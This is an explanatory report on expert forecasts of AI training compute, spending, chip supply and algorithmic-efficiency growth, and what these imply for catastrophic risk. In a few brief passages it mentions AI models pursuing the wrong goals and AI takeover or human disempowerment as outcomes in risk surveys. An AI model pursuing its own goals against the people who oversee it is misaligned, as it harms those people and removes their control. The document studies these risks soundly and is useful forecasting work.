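# Expert forecasts of AI compute and data growth, and what they imply for catastrophic risk

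## What do these forecasts measure, and who makes them?

Forecasts of AI growth cover how much computation developers will use to build AI systems, how much money they will spend on it, how much data they will train on and how efficient their methods will be. People forecast these quantities because more resources have so far meant more capable systems, and because counts of chips or dollars are easier to project than judgements about intelligence. Some people also use the forecasts to estimate how soon AI might cause a catastrophe, or how likely that is. Those estimates require several further steps, each of them uncertain.

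### What goes into a model

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers find good values for the parameters by training the model. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, compares the output with the data and adjusts the parameters slightly. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. Language models are trained mostly on text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). They measure the size of a dataset by counting its tokens.

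Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running constantly at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest known training run on the list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is the one for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single A100 about 50,000 years at its rated speed.

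As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with ten times the compute will usually want more data as well as a larger model, and a shortage of data can limit what the extra compute achieves.

There is less agreement on what to include in the count than on the unit. Training usually starts with a long run on general data (pre-training) and continues with stages that shape the model's behaviour or strengthen particular skills (post-training). Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added only about 1% to the total. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting everything. Heim and Koessler wrote before OpenAI released the first reasoning models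 in September 2024. Those models rely more on post-training, so counting only pre-training has probably become a worse guide. Many published figures are also outside estimates, and *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) marks which ones developers reported.

Price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and it rises when chipmakers offer more speed for the money. Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, for instance through a better model design. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats these as two separate reasons why training gets cheaper. A developer who gets twice as many FLOP per dollar and needs half as many pays a quarter of the old price.

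### Two identities

Two equations tie these quantities together:

*training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar*

*effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency*

Spending here means the cost of computation for the training run itself, excluding salaries and abandoned experiments. Training compute is spending multiplied by chip performance per dollar, so their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of 3.5× a year for training costs and 1.49× a year for chip performance per dollar. The product is 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time. The comparison is inexact because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. It still suggests that increased spending accounts for most of the growth, and Epoch AI reaches the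 same conclusion for the whole period since 2010.

Effective compute measures gains from better algorithms and more hardware on one scale. In an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a developer trains a new model with twice the compute of an old one, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken four times the old model's compute, so effective compute has grown fourfold (2 × 2). In an early use of the idea, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

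The efficiency gain need not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method A′ over an old method A as a function f(C), such that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. Where f(C) = 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute. But f can vary with C, because an innovation may save little in a small run and a great deal in a large one. A claim that algorithms have become ten times better is therefore incomplete without the scale of the comparison. As training runs grow, an old innovation whose savings increase with scale can look like new algorithmic progress.

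Forecasters also have to define "the same performance." Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, but METR points out that perplexity misses the gains from newer post-training methods. For one forecasting question, METR resorted to a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of two models. This measure covers more of what people care about but is much harder to check.

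### Converting growth rates

Authors express the same growth as a doubling time, an annual growth factor, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of g = 2^(1/T) each year, so T = log 2 / log g. It gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year. For example, compute that grows 5× a year doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, and gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

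| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6× |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 32× |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | about 1,000× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 3,100× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000× |

Small differences in annual growth rates compound quickly. Forecasts of 4× and 5× growth a year differ by a factor of three after five years.

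Researchers often express algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) treats a yearly halving of that requirement as a yearly doubling of effective compute. When compute and efficiency both grow, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add. If training compute doubles every six months and efficiency every twelve, effective compute grows by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, which is 8× a year or a doubling every four months.

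### Who makes the forecasts

Trend modellers, such as the staff of Epoch AI, collect past data that others can observe and check, fit a curve to it and extend the curve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that similar methods have done reasonably well in related fields, citing Moore's law for computer chips. (Language models drafted most of that review, which the think tank RAND published, and researchers checked it.) The method assumes past trends will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a shortage. A steady average can also hide jumps. According to Epoch AI, price-performance was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

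Domain experts answer from their knowledge of the subject, usually in surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers describes a common design in which organisers put many of the questions to a random subset of participants. Those who answer a question are a fair sample of all participants, though not necessarily of the researchers who ignored the invitation. Experts know the techniques and obstacles at first hand, and repeated surveys show how their views change. However, they have no checkable track record on the long-run future of AI. Sarma and colleagues add that a question's wording can greatly change the answers, and that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

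"Expert" is also a loose label. For a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, METR recruited eight experts for their experience in either technical research or AI forecasting. One of them had a doctorate in computer science. METR warns that the sample does not represent AI experts in general. Trend modellers can easily qualify as domain experts under criteria like these, so the categories overlap.

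Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In METR's pilot, the term covered people who had finished in the top 2% in any year of that tournament or had been highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more open-minded than the rest and scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge. They also had training in probability, worked in teams, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. A statistical model with these variables explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy (a multiple correlation of 0.64). Superforecasters also tended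 to stay in the top 2%, so luck is a poor explanation of their results.

It is unclear how far this skill carries over to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that were resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. A question about the year 2100 offers no such feedback, and there are few past cases from which to estimate a base rate for an unprecedented technology. But forecasting an AI catastrophe partly means forecasting how governments, armies and companies would respond, and machine learning researchers have no special expertise in that. Some organisers put the same questions to both groups, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and does in its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,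 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the XPT.

### From inputs to harm

AI forecasts can be about inputs ("Training compute will grow tenfold by 2029"), capabilities ("AI will complete month-long research projects without help"), or harm ("AI will cause a million deaths"). Evidence for one is at best partial evidence for the next.

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in several steps. Scaling laws, statistical regularities found in experiments, relate training compute to a model's loss, the error that training reduces. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals, and people also come to rely on them more. Each of these links is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, since some high-compute models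 may be of little concern while certain low-compute models could be dangerous.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into gains across the manufacturing sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A dangerous capability can cause harm even while only a few people have access to it.

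In the METR pilot, respondents forecast AI acceleration and its possible consequences separately. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They also forecast extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year, first unconditionally and then assuming that this acceleration had occurred. Readers can therefore see whether two respondents disagree about the speed of AI progress or about its consequences.

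### What counts as a catastrophe

Surveys use similar words for outcomes of very different sizes. The definitions below come from XPT, from a small follow-up its organisers held in 2023, from LEAP as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and from an expert study of 24 AI risks that the University of Queensland (2026) announced.

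| Survey | Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Study of 24 risks (University of Queensland) | Catastrophic outcome | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights |
| XPT and LEAP | Catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years |
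| XPT | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
| XPT follow-up | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a collapse that holds world output below $1 trillion a year or population below one million for at least a million years |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Extinction or disempowerment | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" |

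A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophic outcome in the study of 24 risks. In LEAP it would count only as a major harm event, because a catastrophe there means more than 800 million deaths at today's population. The probability of a catastrophe in one study is therefore almost no guide to the probability in the other.

"Existential catastrophe" can also cause confusion, because it differs from "catastrophe" in more than scale. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usual definition, as reported in *Extinction of the human species*, a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently destroy most of its chances of a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a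 takeover could happen without mass death, in which case it would not be a catastrophe in XPT's sense. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would be a catastrophe in that sense, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered.

Greaves also points out that an observer shortly after such a takeover could not be certain it was permanent. A forecasting question needs an answer that someone can verify, which probably helps explain why tournament organizers prefer to count deaths. The XPT follow-up kept the word "existential" and defined it precisely, but the definition excludes any AI takeover in which the economy booms and millions of people survive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers that case with the word "disempowerment", which each respondent had to interpret.

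The questions also differ in the cause and time frame they specify. One version of that survey's question covered AI advances in general with no time limit, another covered the same advances within the next 100 years, and a third covered human inability to control advanced AI. XPT's questions covered extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

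## How fast is training compute growing, and how long can that last?

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5× a year, with an uncertainty interval of 4× to 6× (last updated on 5 November 2026). Extending this trend to 2030 assumes that whatever has driven the growth will keep driving it, so the sources of the growth matter as much as the rate.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

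Trend modellers begin by estimating the compute behind each model. If the developer has published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives an answer. Developers of closed models often publish neither, and then researchers have to work from the hardware:

*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training*

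An outside estimate of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two or three even if the number of chips is right. One reason is that outsiders rarely know utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in four months. This implies utilisation of about 30%, since an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second and four months is about 10^7 seconds. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of 15% to 35% for pre-training, a more than twofold difference. Chips also run faster when they work with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu credit the same chip with about 50% more FLOP per second in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit one.

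For its analysis of how long training runs last, Epoch AI included only language models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they were released. This rule ignores how well a model performs, so it excludes even excellent models that used little compute.

The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

*log₁₀ C = a + b × t*

Here C is a model's training compute and t is its publication date in years. A slope b of 0.7 corresponds to growth of 5× a year. Researchers can use the bootstrap to get a 90% interval for the slope. They draw a new sample at random from the models they have, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the line. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the slopes. The interval reflects the uncertainty from which models happen to be in the sample. It doesn't account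 for errors that all the estimates share, or for changes in the trend after the last data point.

Finally, the modeller extends the trend line, which makes the age of the data important. Epoch AI reports that the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, or from the start of 2020 to autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest known run is still that of Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing at 5× a year, it would have risen about tenfold by December 2026. Either developers have done much larger runs without disclosing enough for outsiders to count them, or growth in the largest runs has slowed, and there is too little public data to tell which.

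### Where the growth comes from

The previous section split the growth in training compute into spending (3.5× a year) and chip performance per dollar (1.49×). Part of the growth in spending comes from longer training runs, which cost more even on the same chips. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Spending per day of training has therefore grown by 2.5× a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

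| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending per day of training | 2.5× | just over half |
| More FLOP per dollar | 1.49× | about a quarter |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | about a fifth |

The three rates multiply to 5.2×. They come from slightly different periods, so the shares are rough. Epoch AI itself attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

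That third source may soon dry up. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more time for training, but it also commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years yields effective compute in proportion to

*L × e^(−gL)*

The first factor grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If runs keep lengthening at the current rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Much of that uncertainty comes from the speed of algorithmic progress,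 which the next section covers. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would be under six months.

Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows from 5× a year to about 3.6×, other things being equal, or to about 2.9× if longer runs account for a third of the growth. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several clusters. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so its main calculation leaves out the effect of rising budgets.

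### Power, communication delay and chips

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI examined whether power, chip supply, communication delay and data (covered in its own section below) would allow scaling to continue to 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips the tightest constraints. Starting from Grok 4, a developer would now need to increase training compute only about 3× a year to reach that size by the end of 2030, so the projection could come true even if growth falls below the 5× trend.

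Power does not seem to be limiting the size of the record training run. Epoch AI reports that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and that the largest one known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation it could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in four months, twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is 3.3× a year, so training runs growing 5× a year would eventually outgrow the largest site unless they also became longer.

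Companies' own plans suggest slower growth later in the decade. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo that gives OpenAI's power capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. Reaching that target would take growth of 1.7× a year, after two years of tripling. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year while its power capacity grew 3×, so better hardware has added roughly 1.3× a year. If that continues, even this very ambitious target implies growth in computing power of about 2.3× a year, well below the historical trend.

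Communication delay sets another limit that more chips cannot remove. Training proceeds in steps, and each step needs the results of the one before. Within a step, data must pass through the model's layers in order, and signals take time to travel between chips. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves the model little. A larger model therefore needs more steps, and because each step has a minimum duration, only a limited number fit into a run of fixed length. Epoch AI's 2024 report put this limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, far above any known run.

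Chip supply is growing quickly, though at half the rate of training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when buyers rushed for chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips appear in the data.

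Developers also need these chips to serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry is not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record investment, and Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during 2026. A developer short of capacity may choose to serve paying users rather than start a larger training run.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

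Dean's forecast is the most detailed public projection built up from the supply chain. It supplements AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than any human by the end of that year.

Dean starts with the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total performance). Following Epoch AI's historical trend, he assumes that chips become 1.35× more efficient each year. To estimate growth in the number of chips, he looks at three stages of production: the silicon wafers, the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. He expects packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but divides this by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, so the number of chips grows about 1.65× a year. Combined with the efficiency gains, this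 means world computing power grows roughly 2.25× a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Dean expects wafer supply to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. Wafers are not a bottleneck before then, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. With the same gains in efficiency, growth in world computing power would slow to about 1.7× a year after 2027.

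Dean expects the leading developer's share of world compute to grow 1.5× a year, so that its total compute grows 3.4× a year, and he assumes that training runs take about 40% of that compute until 2027. This gives training runs of 10^27 FLOP ending in May 2025, 4 × 10^27 in February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 in March 2027, which is growth of about 5× a year. Dean describes his figures for production and ownership as relatively well informed and those for usage and individual runs as far more dependent on the scenario, and later evidence is consistent with this.

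| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, perhaps 12–16 million in operation (Epoch AI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16 billion (press reports on OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI's plan) |
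| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The forecasts for the aggregates were about right or slightly low, but the largest known training run was an eighth of the forecast size. Undisclosed runs may explain some of that gap. The assumption that 40% of compute goes to training runs probably explains more of it, as the research spending figures below suggest.

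### Money

The largest AI developers have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has grown by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

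Total chip capacity depends on capital spending. Fortune (2026) lists plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. That 1.7× growth in spending, multiplied by a 1.49× gain in performance per dollar, gives the 2.5× annual growth in chip capacity seen since 2024. But if spending kept growing at 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, so 2.5× is not a cautious lower bound. For training compute to keep growing 4× a year without taking a larger share of chip capacity, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

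Investors must also commit the money before they know how fast revenue will grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that building too much too early could be "ruinous" if forecasts were even slightly off, as Fortune reports. Revenue has so far supported the optimists. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's publications disagree about how long this growth can last. Its trends dashboard says the trends appear set to continue through 2030, while its May 2026 newsletter calls the scaling of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The newsletter is more convincing because it examines who would pay. It does not predict a sudden stop. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years and each new generation would be faster.

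Developers can also choose to delay training. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If training compute grows 5× a year, it grows by a factor of only 1.2 during a six-week delay. Longer or coordinated delays would matter more, and extrapolations of past data don't include them.

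### What different rates imply for 2030

The choice of growth rate matters more than most other uncertainties. If training compute grows by a factor of r each year, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 becomes one of 5 × 10^26 × r^5.5 FLOP by the end of 2030, five and a half years later. The last column of the table shows how many H100-equivalents would complete the 2030 run in nine months at 40% utilisation.

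| Growth per year | Largest run, end of 2030 | Chips for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 8 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 million |
| 3× | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 22 million |
| 4× | 1 × 10^30 FLOP | 110 million |
| 5× | 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 370 million |
| 6× | 9.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 1 billion |

Halving the annual growth rate from 5× to 2.5× makes the final run 45 times smaller. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Dean expects a data centre in 2027 to need 550 watts for each one, and at that efficiency the 5× run would draw about 200 gigawatts and the 2.5× run about 4.5. Chips will be more efficient by 2030, but OpenAI's target for all its work, including research and serving customers, is 30 gigawatts. The 5× case therefore looks very unlikely without an economic transformation, which a figure near 10^29 would not require. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to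 6× is the uncertainty in the past growth rate, not a range for 2030.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders can seldom check their compute estimates against a developer's own numbers, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's models that made this possible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a later clarification noted in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

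These numbers are well below the trend. If the largest training run grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026, at least 25 times the compute of most new Claude models. The numbers are also smaller than Anthropic once led people to expect. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

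The disclosure does not refute the 5× trend, because that trend follows the largest runs and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, points out in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is only one developer, and in 2025 it had less compute than OpenAI. A rival could have done a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP without contradicting Kaplan's statement.

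We should be less confident in the data behind the trend, particularly the recent data. If every estimate were three times too high, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. It would be wrong if the errors were concentrated in recent years, which is plausible because older models are better documented. Suppose estimates were accurate six years ago and are three times too high now. The true growth rate over the whole period would be 5 / 3^(1/6), or about 4.2× a year, still inside Epoch AI's interval. If the whole error had arisen in the last two years, growth over those two years would have been 5 / 3^(1/2), or about 2.9× a year. A fairly large error therefore has little effect on the long-run average but could have a large effect on the current rate, which matters most to a forecaster.

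Nesov had guessed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP of initial training, but he now thinks they needed about half the hardware he had assumed. He also lowered his guess for the frontier run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27, although part of that drop comes from a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit operations. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much a single sentence from a developer can change a careful outside estimate.

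### One run and a company's total compute

A company can spend heavily on compute even if its training runs are small. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company's compute spending has been growing 4× a year. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. With 25% utilisation and a price of $2.25 an hour, both near the middle of their ranges, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in just over two days.

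The rest goes to serving customers and to research. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development. They took the totals for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock market listing documents, and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
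|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The margins of error are wide, but the pattern holds across companies of very different sizes. These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

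Even if a company's compute quadruples, its largest training run may not, because the company could use the new chips for many smaller runs or for answering users' questions. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for a training run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP if it had used them for nothing else for four months. But developers have used most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. The experiments help them find better algorithms, which can make the next large run more efficient.

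## How fast are algorithms becoming more efficient?

Published estimates mostly imply that developers need 2 to 10 times less compute each year to train a model to a given level of performance. That range is much wider than the 4× to 6× range for growth in training compute, partly because data are limited and partly because researchers use the same term for different measurements.

### From a fixed result to a yearly rate

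The basic method is to pick a level of performance and compare the least compute that reached it at two dates. If that amount falls by a factor of R over T years, efficiency improves by a factor of R^(1/T) per year.

The simplest estimate comes from image recognition. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore grew 1.7× a year, and the compute needed halved about every 15 months. This comparison needs almost no statistics, but it covers only one task and one level of accuracy, which soon became modest. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found that the compute needed halved every nine months.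 XPT's organisers also chose ImageNet for their question about efficiency.

Language models are harder to compare because developers rarely retrain a new model to match an old one exactly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7× a year, which people often round to 3×.

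The equation treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, who led that work, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting the assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with a different problem. The best models soon score close to the maximum on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), so no single benchmark can track progress for long. They therefore combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

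*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. A second equation relates capability to training compute F:

*C = k × ln F + b*

Here k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F, where F is compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, ln F would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year, which means multiplying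 compute by e^1.77, or about 6. Algorithms are therefore becoming about 6× more efficient a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 4.6 months.

The result is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute adds little capability, most of the improvement must come from algorithms. The first two LLaMA families give gains of 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×.

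*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives an even higher figure. It uses only models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a separate line for each level. The combined rate depends on subjective weights for the levels.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Halving time |
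|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | ImageNet results | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 9 months (4–25) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× (1–50×) | 4.6 months (2 months to never) |
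| MIRI | Models using the least compute at each level | 60× | 2 months |

Estimates fitted to individual capability levels are often based on a handful of models, and some have produced absurd rates such as 30,000× a year. In February 2026, Ho's best guess, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He said the guess might change from day to day.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

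Ho finds his own estimate puzzling. Progress of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Better data probably explains part of the efficiency gain. Developers now filter web text heavily and generate synthetic data aimed at the skills they want. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI therefore calls the term "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer.

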